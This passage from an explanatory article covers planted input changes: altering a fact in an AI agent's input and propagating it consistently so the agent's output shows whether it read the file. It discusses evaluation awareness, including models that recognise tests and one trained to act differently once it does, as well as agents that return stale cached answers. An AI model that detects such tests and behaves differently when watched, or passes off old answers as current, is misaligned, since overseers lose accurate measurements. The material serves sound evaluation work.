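# Keeping a planted input change consistent with everything that depends on it

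## What a planted change is and what depends on it

A planted change is a fact that an evaluator alters in an AI agent's input to see whether the agent's output responds. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, usually by reading files, querying databases or running code. Suppose an agent summarises a company's sales report every month. An evaluator can copy the report, change one sales figure in the copy, run the agent on both reports and compare the summaries. The unchanged report is the original version. The altered version contains the planted change and every other edit the evaluator made to support it. If the summary of the altered version still contains the old figure, the agent did not get that figure from the file.

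The supporting edits are necessary because other parts of a file usually depend on the changed fact. A dependent is any statement, number, line of code or record whose truth or fitness depends on that fact. Propagation means finding the dependents and revising those that no longer hold. If the evaluator misses one, its conflict with the changed fact is called a leftover contradiction. A leftover contradiction can reveal to the agent that it is being tested, and it can spoil the measurement even when nobody notices it.

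### Why evaluators change the input

Planted changes are useful mainly because an evaluator often can't tell right away from an agent's summary whether it is right. The work may be long, or the correct answer may be hard to find. Software testers have the same difficulty and call it the test oracle problem. An oracle is whatever determines the correct output for a given input. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) lists the problem among the most significant challenges in software testing.

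Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way around it. The tester runs the program again on a related input and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points x and y in a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that the returned path, of length p, is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest path from y to x must also have length p, and for any point on the path, the shortest distances from x to that point and from that point to y must add up to p. A mismatch proves that the program has a bug, though passing these checks only raises the tester's confidence.

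A planted change applies this method to an agent, but the change must alter the correct answer. Some relations, such as the one for the reversed trip, predict that the output will stay the same, and an agent that ignored its input would always pass a check based on one of them.

An agent can give an old answer to a new input in several ways. An agent that works from a template may keep last month's sentences and replace the date. Others use a cache, a store of earlier answers that saves time and money. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) points out that such caches, first built for chatbots, assume that the output depends only on the prompt, whereas an agent's output often depends on outside data as well. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (Merchant, Bhure and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator who asks for the status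 of work order WO-1234. The question is worded the same before and after the order closes, so a cache that matches only on wording will return the old status. The paper also describes questions about "Chiller 6" and "Chiller 9", which a cache that matches on similar wording can easily confuse even though the answers are unrelated.

Merchant and colleagues built a more careful cache, which sorts questions by their dependence on time and then checks each candidate match. In a test of 80 questions, it answered 36 from storage with a precision of 0.75, so it used nine stored answers that it should not have. The errors clustered on questions that differed from a stored one only in the name of the machine or sensor. These figures are for changed questions, whereas a planted change alters the data and keeps the question the same, as in the work-order case. A cache keyed only to the question would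 fail every time in that situation.

A model with no cache can also return an old answer. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took published maths problems, hid one of the numbers, supplied the original answer as a known fact and asked for the hidden number. The models gave the original answer between 0.2% and 5.7% of the time, depending on the problem set. In one case a model correctly worked out −1, rejected it because a number of feet cannot be negative, and settled on 20, the answer to the original problem. The 5.7% comes from a crude version of the method that often left the original question in the prompt beside the new one, so some of those models may have answered the wrong question. With natural wording the highest rate was 2.9%. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence of memorisation suggestive, since they could not inspect the training data.

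Two other projects have designs similar to planted changes. *LastingBench* (2025) describes rewriting the key evidence in a passage to contradict what a model already knows, in part to test whether the model adapts to the revised text. *MemHarness* (2026) tests agents that store lessons from earlier tasks, using 2,000 examples in which a small edit makes a stored lesson inapplicable or misleading. In one shopping task the lesson is to click "Buy Now", but in the edited version the price exceeds the $50 limit. An agent that checks the lesson against the current page goes back to searching.

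### What a planted change has to satisfy

The correct output must change in a way that the evaluator can predict. Otherwise, an unchanged output may still be correct. For example, an evaluator who slightly lowers a region's sales and then asks the agent which region sold the most learns nothing if the same region still leads. The evaluator has to work out the expected output before running the agent, which requires knowing which other values depend on the changed one. If the altered file still contains the old total, an agent that reads the file and copies that total will look as though it never read the file.

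The agent must also not recognise the change as a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. An agent that normally reuses old answers might read the whole file carefully if it suspects a test, and the evaluator would then record diligence that the agent doesn't usually show.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify transcripts from a mixture of evaluations and real use. It scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The transcripts came from ordinary benchmarks and the models knew what to look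 for, so the scores don't measure how often a working agent would notice one altered number.

In a better-known case from 2024, Anthropic's testers inserted a sentence about pizza toppings into a collection of documents on programming languages, startups and finding work one loves, then asked Claude 3 Opus a question that the sentence answered. The model's output, which VentureBeat reproduced, included the sentence but described it as out of place and added that someone might have put it there as a joke or to test the model's attention. The sentence stood out because its subject didn't match the documents. An altered sales figure in a sales report fits the subject, so if anything exposes it, it is more likely to be a conflict with the rest of the report.

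Models that recognise a test do not always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently once it recognised a test. An evaluator who cannot tell which kind of model they are testing has reason to keep the planted change hidden.

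### A sales report with one changed figure

A short report lists sales for three regions: North 120, South 80 and West 50, a total of 250. Four sentences follow the figures.

- North made almost half of sales.
- North was the largest region.
- North's team got a bonus because it passed its target of 100.
- North had signed two new customers in January.

The evaluator changes North from 120 to 90.

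| Line | With North at 120 | With North at 90 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and West | 80 and 50 | 80 and 50 | Stay as they are |
| Total | 250 | 220 | Must change |
| "Almost half of sales" | 48% | 40.9% | No longer fits |
| "Largest region" | 120 against 80 | 90 against 80 | Still true |
| Bonus for passing 100 | Passed by 20 | Missed by 10 | Fails |
| Two customers in January | Came before the sales | Came before the sales | Open |

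The total falls by 30, from 250 to 220. North's share falls from 48% (120/250) to 40.9% (90/220), and few people would call that almost half. The shares of South and West rise from 32% to 36.4% and from 20% to 22.7%, although their sales are unchanged. This report doesn't mention those two shares, but in a pie chart all three slices would have to change.

The bonus sentence no longer holds because 90 is below the target. The evaluator could delete it, or rewrite it to say that the team missed its target and got no bonus. Lowering the target to 80 would also restore consistency, but the target would then be a second changed fact with its own dependents, perhaps in a planning document that lists every region's target.

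The January sentence differs from the rest because the new customers presumably contributed to the sales. A region that sold 90 might have signed two customers, one, or none. Arithmetic alone can't determine whether the sentence should stay, because that depends on what kind of alternative past the evaluator wants the altered version to describe.

Much of this depends on the choice of 90. If North's sales are *n*, the total is *n* + 130 and North's share is *n*/(*n* + 130). North passes its target when *n* is above 100 and is the largest region when *n* is above 80. "Almost half" has no exact cutoff, but a reader who expects at least 45% will accept it until *n* falls below about 107. Changing North to 110 would therefore have kept all four sentences true, and only the total would have needed correcting. Changing it to 75 would have made South the largest region.

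### The kinds of dependence

**Arithmetic dependence** means that one number is calculated from another, as with the total and the share. In a spreadsheet, the calculation is visible. Microsoft's Excel help page *Display the relationships between formulas and cells* defines a dependent cell as one whose formula refers to another cell, so if D10 contains the formula =B5, D10 is a dependent of B5. Prose also contains many calculations, but they aren't visible. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and Pake, 2026) describes a tool that looks for phrases in an article that a program could compute from the data. Besides sums and averages, it identifies comparisons such as "better than", superlatives such as "largest" and trend words such as "growing".

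**Definitional dependence** holds when the meaning of a word, or a fixed rule, makes a statement true or false given the changed fact. "Largest region" means the region with the highest sales, so the three figures determine which region it is. (A program can compute this too, so the line between arithmetic and definition is not sharp.) Mathematics has long chains of this kind. Autexier, David and colleagues (2011), in *Workflows for the Management of Change in Science, Technologies, Engineering and Mathematics*, describe a lemma about balanced binary trees whose proof relies on the definitions of "binary tree" and "balanced". Anyone who changes a definition has to revisit the proof, and perhaps the lemma itself. They note that such a connection is easy to see in principle, but people are likely to overlook it in practice, especially when many other definitions lie in between.

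**Descriptive wording** depends on a fact more loosely. "Almost half" describes 48% fairly and 40.9% poorly, but no rule fixes where it stops being fair. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) studies this in artificial research papers. In one example, an editor changes the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80. The paper also calls the dataset "medium-scale", "neither tiny nor sprawling" and "spanning a few hundred items". None of these phrases fits 80 documents, and a search for "215" would find none of them. Kruthof also ran a language model over 199 recent real papers on benchmarks and datasets in language processing, and it found qualitative claims resting on a number in 74 of them (37.2%). That figure covers one genre and relies on the model's judgement, but such claims are surely at least as common in business reports.

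**Causal dependence** holds when one event brings about another. North's sales led to the bonus, and we may suppose the January customers led to the sales. The difference from definitional dependence matters because effects can have other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains that, on these theories, a cause and its effect must be distinct events, neither of which is part of the other or implies it. Writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry", so it does not cause it, even though someone who had not written "rr" would not have written "Larry". Likewise, selling 120 does not cause North to pass a target of 100, because selling 120 is passing the target. The bonus payment is a separate event, and the company might have paid one anyway, perhaps for good customer service. So the bonus sentence contains a definitional dependence (the target)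 and a causal one (the payment). If the sales figure is changed to 90, the stated reason for the bonus is false whether or not the company paid it.

**Statistical dependence** holds when two facts usually vary together, whether or not either causes the other. Suppose the report also listed delivery costs of 12 for North, 8 for South and 5 for West, originally 10% of sales in each region. After the evaluator changes North's sales to 90, its delivery cost is 13.3% of sales. No statement in the report is now false, and a region can have an expensive quarter. But the pattern breaks exactly where the evaluator made the change, and someone who plots the figures may ask why.

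**Agreement with outside sources** is the kind the evaluator controls least. Another copy of the report may sit in a shared folder or an email attachment, and Excel's tracing can't follow a dependent into another workbook unless that workbook is open. The company may have published its total of 250 in a filing that the agent can look up. A change can also conflict with common knowledge, as when a document moves a famous battle to another century and nearly every reader, human or model, already knows the real date. *LastingBench* conflicts with a model's knowledge on purpose, to distinguish reading the document from remembering the answer. An evaluator who wants the change to pass unnoticed will usually do better to alter a private fact, such as one region's sales, than a famous one.

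### The fact graph

A fact graph is a diagram with an arrow from each fact to the statements that depend on it. The graph for the sales report has the following arrows.

- The sales of North, South and West → the total
- North's sales and the total → North's share
- North's share → "almost half of sales"
- The sales of North, South and West → "largest region"
- North's sales and the target of 100 → North passed its target
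- North passed its target → the bonus
- The January customers → North's sales

All the arrows except the last start at the regional figures or at something that depends on them. The last arrow points to North's sales, so the January sentence needs separate treatment. Strictly speaking, that sentence does not depend on North's sales. The delivery costs would need a line without an arrowhead, because the figures show only that costs and sales move together.

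A direct dependent is one arrow away from the changed fact, and an indirect dependent is more than one arrow away. The total depends directly on North's sales, and the bonus depends on them indirectly, through the target. North's share is both a direct and an indirect dependent, because it is North's sales divided by the total, which includes North's sales. An evaluator who updates only the numerator gets 90/250, or 36%, which is wrong but looks like a careful correction.

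Kruthof's graphs have the same structure. The number of documents leads to an intermediate fact, the size category, which leads to the sentences that describe it in various words. In the artificial papers, an average of 15.6 sentences must change after a single edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which concerns changes to the facts stored inside a model, checks consequences only up to two steps from the edited fact, because the full set can be very large. It also checks whether the change carries over to other names for the same thing, which is easy to forget in a document. If a later page of the sales report calls North "Region 1", the graph also needs the sentences that use that name.

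### Why a dependent need not change

An arrow in the graph means that a statement's truth or fitness depends on a fact, but changing the fact doesn't always make the statement false. For example, the total and the sentence "North was the largest region" both depend on North's sales. The total changes with every unit, while the sentence stays true for any figure above 80. If the figure is changed to 90, the sentence needs no revision.

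The graph therefore supplies a list of things to check. Autexier and colleagues designed their system for mathematical documents to work this way. After a change, it lists the items that may be affected, and the author decides whether each one really is and how to adapt it. They add that an adaptation can create new impacts. For instance, removing North's bonus could make a line in the payroll budget inconsistent, and the evaluator had no reason to check that line until the bonus was removed.

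Kruthof sorts sentences into those that state the edited fact, those that must change because of it, and unrelated ones that an editor should protect. The "largest region" sentence doesn't quite fit any of these groups, because it is related to the change but should stay as it is. It is also the sentence that a hasty evaluator is most likely to damage. After lowering North's figure, the evaluator may soften the phrase to "one of the larger regions". This is true but gains nothing, and the vaguer phrase may itself be an editing trace, a sign of rewriting such as an odd expression or a shift in style.

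## Which facts should change and which should stay fixed

It is still unsettled whether the sentence about North's two January customers should change. Those customers are a cause of the sales figure that the evaluator changed, and a lower figure doesn't make the sentence false.

The kind of edit determines what the evaluator should do with the sentence. A counterfactual edit changes a fact and its effects but nothing else in the scenario, so North keeps its two customers. An associational edit changes a fact and whatever usually goes with it, including its causes. Regions that sell less have usually signed fewer customers, so this edit might reduce the two customers to one.

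### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out a three-step procedure for answering counterfactual questions. The first step is to infer the background, the unstated circumstances that must have held for events to turn out as they did. The second is to intervene by setting one fact to its new value, ignoring what would normally determine it. The third is to work out the effects of that change, using the background from the first step.

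*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) shows the arithmetic with three quantities. X causes Y, and X and Y both cause Z. Each quantity also has a background term (*a*, *b* and *c*, respectively) that stands for everything the model leaves out.

- X = *a*
- Y = X + *b*
- Z = X + Y + *c*

Suppose X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 2, and we want to know what would have happened if Y had been 3. The only background values that fit these observations are *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = −1. The intervention replaces the equation for Y with Y = 3. The other two equations then give X = 1 and Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, so X, the cause of Y, is unchanged and Z, its effect, rises by one.

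An associational answer is instead an average over all the cases in which Y happens to be 3. If the background terms vary independently around zero with equal spread, X averages 1.5 in those cases and Z averages 4.5. X is higher than before because a high Y is partly a sign of a high X. Z is higher partly for that reason and partly because the average case lacks the original case's −1. The associational answer therefore changes the cause and loses some particulars of the original case.

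The same contrast appears in ordinary language. *CoBe*, a 2026 Columbia University benchmark by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, introduces it with a text stating that Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy, probably acting alone, and that Kennedy died. If Oswald had not shot him, Kennedy would have lived. But if we know only that Kennedy died, and suppose that Oswald did not in fact shoot him, then someone else did. Philosophers have long used this pair of conditionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" can be true while "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've" is false.

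Raghavan and colleagues write the two questions as formulas. T is the text, A is whether Oswald shoots (1 for yes, 0 for no), C is whether anyone else shoots, and B is whether Kennedy lives (1) or dies (0).

- **Counterfactual:** P(T_{A=0} | A=1, B=0, C=0). This is the probability of each possible text if something had stopped Oswald from shooting, given that he did shoot, Kennedy died and nobody else fired. The facts after the bar describe the original scenario and supply the background, such as Kennedy's public schedule and his security. The subscript is the intervention.
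- **Associational:** P(T | A=0, B=0). This is the probability of each possible text among cases in which Oswald did not shoot and Kennedy died. The formula has no intervention, and the original shooting plays no part in it.

### How well models make counterfactual edits

CoBe contains 2,377 short scenarios, averaging 38 words, in seven domains from medicine to the arts. A model has to rewrite each scenario as if some event had gone differently. In one, Professor Vance has noticed that the night sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a rare comet. The clouds would still have come if he had played music, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that he would have had a clear view.

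Raghavan and colleagues check each rewrite for five types of error, and a single error makes it invalid.

- **Changing something that is not an effect.** Asked to suppose that a steel alloy had not fractured, Claude Opus 4.7 lowered the carbon content that had made it brittle. The carbon was a cause, so it should have stayed high.
- **Leaving an effect as it was.** When a bartender mixes an Old Fashioned instead of a Margarita, the green citrus wedge on the floor should go.
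- **Using the wrong connecting word.** If a server room stays cool in a record heatwave, it does so despite the heat, and "due to the heatwave" is wrong.
- **Moving a quantity in the wrong direction.** If a studio streams a film on the day it reaches cinemas, box office revenue should fall.
- **Changing an unstated circumstance.** A woman who walks east across the Brooklyn Bridge at 6 pm instead of 8 am should have the sun behind her, because the sun still sets in the west. Llama3-8B put it in front of her.

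Claude Opus 4.7 judged the rewrites against criteria written for each scenario. GPT-5.4-Pro scored 55.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 itself 52.4%. The five smaller open models scored between 33.6% and 48.5%. Each score is an average across three wordings of the request, and the wording made almost no difference.

The models changed facts that should have stayed fixed more often than they missed facts that should have changed. *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (2021) reported that much older language models also tended to over-edit. When an evaluator asks a model to write the altered version, extra changes may therefore be a bigger risk than leftover contradictions. The balance could differ in a long file, where dependent facts are harder to find than in a 38-word text.

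Claude was both judge and contestant, which is an obvious weakness. It finished last of the three flagship models, so any favouritism didn't win it first place, but only 3.3 points separate first from last. The comparison with human raters is more informative. Three experts graded 100 rewrites from one model. They were unanimous on 65, and their Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.5. The judge agreed with the majority on 77 of the 100, with a similar kappa of 0.55. In 21 of the 23 disagreements, the judge rejected a rewrite that the majority had accepted.

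The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the majority of human raters accepted 67 rewrites and the judge accepted 48. If that gap holds across the benchmark, human graders would have given the models much higher scores. Raghavan and colleagues defend the judge's strictness, arguing that some cases needed specialist knowledge and others contained grammatical errors that the raters let pass.

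Some of the criteria are debatable too. In one scenario, someone hears that parking near a temple fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. The request is to rewrite the text so that there is plenty of parking all morning. The criteria require the early departure to stay, because the ceremony is in the morning, but many readers would think the person left so early because of the parking. GPT-5.4-Pro moved the departure to after sunrise and failed.

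The raters also had instructions, with an example, to reject any rewrite that changed earlier events. Their agreement therefore shows that people can apply the rule to some extent, but not that they would understand the question this way without being told. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people hold the past fixed in some contexts and revise it in others to explain the supposed event. A model that lowers the carbon in the steel may be giving a reasonable answer to a different question. The same can't be said of Professor Vance's clear sky, because his music has no influence on the weather.

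### The surgeon's record

Another of CoBe's scenarios resembles a file that an evaluator might give to an agent. A surgeon sees a clear fracture of the left femur on a patient's MRI scan, so he schedules surgery. The staff find everything in order and prepare the operating room. The model has to rewrite the text as if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy instead.

In the expected counterfactual edit, the surgeon recommends physiotherapy despite the broken bone, and the baffled staff take the matter to the hospital's medical board. Claude Opus 4.7 instead wrote that the bone was intact, that the patient had inflamed soft tissue, and that the staff processed the referral. The counterfactual edit produces a strange record because it changes only the treatment and its effects. Claude's associational edit produces an ordinary record, but it also changes the diagnosis.

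A counterfactual edit isolates the cause of any change in the agent's output, but an associational edit looks more natural, so it should be less likely to make the agent suspicious. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent that summarises patient records takes the treatment from the record or guesses it from the diagnosis. If a counterfactual edit changes the treatment to physiotherapy but keeps the fracture, an agent that reads the treatment will report physiotherapy, and an agent that guesses will report surgery. If an associational edit removes the fracture as well, both agents will report physiotherapy and the evaluator can't tell them apart.

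This argument follows from the definitions of the two edits. Raghavan and colleagues did not measure how natural the rewrites looked or whether a reader would suspect a test.

Even a counterfactual edit is an imperfect test of whether an agent read the changed fact. An agent might read the treatment correctly, decide that physiotherapy for a broken femur must be a clerical error, and write "surgery" in its summary. The evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the agent never read the treatment. An agent could also infer the new treatment from the complaint to the medical board without reading the treatment itself, because a counterfactual edit leaves the causes fixed but revises the effects.

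The evaluator could also plant the change in the diagnosis. If the planted change is "no fracture", then physiotherapy is one of its effects, and Claude's ordinary-looking record becomes a counterfactual edit. The same text can therefore be either kind of edit, depending on which fact the evaluator meant to change. *Transporting the Past* (2026) explains why this happens: an intervention on a fact that has causes within the scenario cuts it off from those causes, and the result may not be the alternative history anyone intended. Changing a fact with no stated causes avoids the problem, but the evaluator would then be testing whether the summary responds to the diagnosis, which is a different question. A fact near the start of a causal chain also usually has more dependent facts to revise.

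### When the two aims agree

The dilemma is harder for some facts than for others. Von Kügelgen and colleagues start from the idea that causal laws and background conditions together determine everything that happens, so an event could have been different only if a law had been broken or the background had been different. Pearl's intervention breaks a law by overriding the usual causes of the fact. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every law in place and changes the background instead, preferably as little as possible.

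In their numerical example, there are many ways to reach Y = 3 without breaking a law.

| How Y comes to be 3 | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention on Y | 1 | 3 |
| Raise Y's own background term *b* from 1 to 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Raise X from 1 to 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Raise X and *b* to 1.5 each | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Average of all cases in which Y is 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Raising Y's own background term gives the same values as the intervention. So if a fact can plausibly vary for reasons the document doesn't mention, the evaluator can change it without altering its stated causes, and the document will still be plausible. The surgeon's decision can't vary much for such reasons, because a clear fracture of the femur nearly always leads to the same treatment.

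North could easily sell 90 with two new customers, perhaps because they placed small orders or because older customers bought less. The January sentence should therefore stay. Cutting the number of customers to one would change a second fact without making the report more believable.

The answer would be different if the report also included the two January customers' orders, at 60 each, and the fact that North sold to nobody else. The sales figure would then have to be 120, and no unmentioned circumstance could bring it down to 90. The evaluator could plant the change in one of the orders, lowering it to 30, and treat the regional total as a dependent. If the report only described the two customers as the largest North had ever signed, a figure of 90 would be possible but surprising. The evaluator would have to decide whether a surprising report is better than one with two changed facts.

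### Closest possible worlds

These choices rest on an older question in philosophy about what makes a counterfactual sentence true. David Lewis answered it with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. His best-known example, which the lecture handout *Counterfactuals* (2025) reproduces, is "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". On his account, this means that kangaroos topple over in any world where they have no tails but everything else is as close to our world as possible. Robert Stalnaker developed a similar theory at about the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Stalnaker, unlike Lewis, assumed that there is never more than one closest world.

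A counterfactual edit can be thought of as a description of a close world. If several worlds tie for closest, as Lewis allowed, several altered versions may be equally good. For instance, either way of repairing the bonus sentence in the sales report would work.

The usual objection is that closeness depends on how one weighs different kinds of similarity. A world with the same fracture and an odd surgeon matches the original in the patient's body, while a world with a healthy bone and a sensible surgeon matches it in normal medical practice. The word "close" doesn't settle which match counts for more. Lewis proposed a set of weights and accepted a "small miracle", a local break in the laws that lets the supposed event happen while the past stays the same. Under his weights, the world with the odd surgeon is closer. Kment gives counterexamples to those weights in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*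 and argues for a different principle.

An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute, but does have to state which facts will stay fixed. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives a formal way to do this. In its framework, the closest state may include changes to earlier events, unless the relevant facts are on a list of things that must stay as they are. Fixing the whole background rules out any change to the past, while fixing only some of the causes allows some changes. For a planted change, the evaluator can write the list before editing. In the surgeon's record, the list would include the fracture if the test is about the treatment. A second person can also check the altered version against the list.

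### RippleEdits

In a 2023 paper on changing the facts stored in a model, Cohen and colleagues introduced the RippleEdits benchmark, which offers a more specific checklist for facts about people, places and organisations. Four of its criteria cover related facts that must change, and two cover facts that must not. Suppose an edit gives Anna, a novelist with one brother, a second brother called Tom.

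| Criterion | Example | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Tom's sister | Must become Anna |
| Compositionality I | The employer of Anna's new brother | Must become Tom's employer |
| Compositionality II | The brothers of the author of Anna's novel | Must now include Tom |
| Subject aliasing | The brothers of Anna under her pen name | Must now include Tom |
| Preservation | Anna's first brother | Must stay |
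| Relation specificity | Anna's birthplace | Must stay |

Compositionality I adds a step after the link from Anna to Tom, leading to a fact about Tom. Compositionality II adds a step before that link, starting from something else, here the novel, and reaching Tom through Anna. The second kind is easier to miss in a document because a sentence about the novel's author may name neither Anna nor Tom.

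These criteria cover logic and identity, but not whether Anna would have had a different childhood with a second brother. The checklist therefore can't replace a decision about causes, such as the one about the January customers.

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues found that the editing methods of the time often failed to update related facts consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. Later methods have improved unevenly. *SUIT* (2025) compares three methods that edit a model's weights, on 100 edits about well-known subjects. The newer two, AlphaEdit and SUIT, scored a perfect 1.0 on both subject aliasing and preservation, while the older MEMIT scored 0.13 and 0.07. But all three scored between 0.19 and 0.26 on logical generalisation, and zero on compositionality II.

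*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports higher figures for logical generalisation, 0.33 for the model LLaDA and 0.50 for the model Dream. These come from only nine and eight edits respectively, too few to show progress.

*PropMEND* (2025) reports that for 31.9% of the propagation questions in its RippleEdits test set, the answer appears word for word in the edited fact. A model can get those right by copying, so a good score may overstate how well it works out the consequences of an edit. RippleEdits can also miss damage because it only tests facts within two steps of the edit, and *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) found that edits can disturb facts much further away.

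These later results all concern facts stored in a model's weights. A model that rewrites a document has the new fact in its input, which is closer to the prompt method that did best in 2023. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well it would revise a report.

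## What counts as a small edit

An evaluator who has decided which facts to change and which to keep can still write many altered versions. The usual advice is to choose the smallest, but there are at least four ways to measure size, and an edit that is small by one may be large by another.

The simplest measure counts the characters or words that differ between the two versions. It ignores meaning, so changing 120 to 920 counts as one character, while changing it to 119 counts as two. Counting the sentences touched gives a better idea of how far an edit spreads through a file, although a sentence with one new comma counts as much as one that was completely rewritten.

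An evaluator can also count the changed facts, but should include only those they chose to alter, not those that changed as a result. If the evaluator lowers North's sales from 120 to 90, the total falls too, but only the sales figure counts as a changed fact.

Distance in meaning compares the two texts as wholes. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) use a common version in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. If the lists are *e* and *e′*, their cosine similarity is *e*·*e′* / (‖*e*‖‖*e′*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. This score can stay high even when a small word changes the meaning. For example, "North's team got a bonus" and "North's team got no bonus" would probably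 score as close, although they contradict each other.

### When the fewest words leave the most contradictions

The sales report shows how the measures can give different results. Its first line gives the regional figures and the total, and four sentences follow. The table compares four ways of lowering North's sales, counting each number as one word.

| Edit | Words replaced | Lines touched | Facts chosen | Contradictions left |
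|---|---|---|---|---|
| North to 90, nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| North to 90; total, share and bonus revised | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| North to 90; total and share revised, target lowered to 80 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| North to 110; total revised | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the total becomes 220, "almost half" becomes "about 40%", and the team now "got no bonus because it missed its target". The edit in the first row changes the fewest words but creates the most contradictions, because the total, the share and the bonus all conflict with the new figure. An evaluator who only minimised the number of changed words would choose the first row.

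"Minimal" therefore has to mean the smallest edit that keeps the input consistent. If *x* is the original version and *d* is the chosen measure of size, the evaluator looks for the altered version *x′* with the lowest *d*(*x*, *x′*) among those that contain the planted change and no leftover contradictions.

The choice of *d* still matters. Lowering the target changes one fewer word than rewriting the bonus sentence, but it changes a second fact. It seems best to count changed facts first and use word count only to break ties, because every extra changed fact gives the evaluator another possible explanation for a change in the output.

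Changing North to 110 looks better than any of the edits that use 90, but it works only if the correct summary changes as a result. A summary that lists only the regions that passed their targets would be the same for 110 as for 120.

### Contrast sets

In language model research, a set of test examples with small edits that change the right answer is called a contrast set. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed adding contrast sets to existing test datasets, because test data often contain accidental regularities that let a model score well without the intended skill. For example, in DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic on a passage, the most frequent answer to "How many...?" is 2.

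The definition of a contrast set starts with a test example *x* and its right answer *y*. The local decision boundary around *x* is the set of all pairs (*x′*, *y′*) in which *y′* is the right answer to *x′* and the distance *d*(*x*, *x′*) is less than a limit ε. A contrast set is any sample of these pairs, typically chosen so that *y′* differs from *y*. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it answers every example in it correctly.

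The definition doesn't specify *d*. Gardner and colleagues relied on experts, rather than a formula, to judge what was similar but meaningfully different. The experts were language researchers who knew the datasets well and in most cases had created them. They listed the skills a dataset was meant to test, then altered examples to target those skills. One edit replaces "once" with "before" in "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", which reverses the order of events. Most examples took one to three minutes each, so 1,000 took roughly 17 to 50 hours. Examples about sentence structure took 15 minutes each.

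They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each.

| Dataset | Task | Original score | Contrast score | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
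| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Who or what does a phrase refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Timing and frequency of events | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The scores use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are safe. Every model did worse on the altered examples, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The altered examples might have been harder, so the researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, with nobody answering examples they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. Some of the model's 15.1-point loss on Quoref may therefore reflect harder questions. All of these models date from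 2020 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how a current agent would do.

Adversarial examples are nearly the opposite of contrast sets. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model change its answer while the right answer stays the same. On a contrast set, the model fails if it keeps its old answer when the edit changes the right one.

A planted change has to alter the right answer, as the edits in a contrast set do, because an agent that never opened the file could also produce an unchanged right answer. The edit therefore has a minimum size. If a summary reports only whether North passed its target of 100, North's sales must fall to 100 or below. North's share is then at most 43.5%, so "almost half" needs revising, as do the total and the bonus.

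Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process because examples chosen to defeat one model reflect that model's quirks. Likewise, an evaluator who tries many planted changes and keeps only those the agent missed will overstate how often the agent ignores its input. Gardner and colleagues also warn that a contrast set can expose a failure but can't prove that a model is right everywhere near the original example. Similarly, an agent that updates North's figure may still reuse last month's text about South.

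### Counterfactually augmented data

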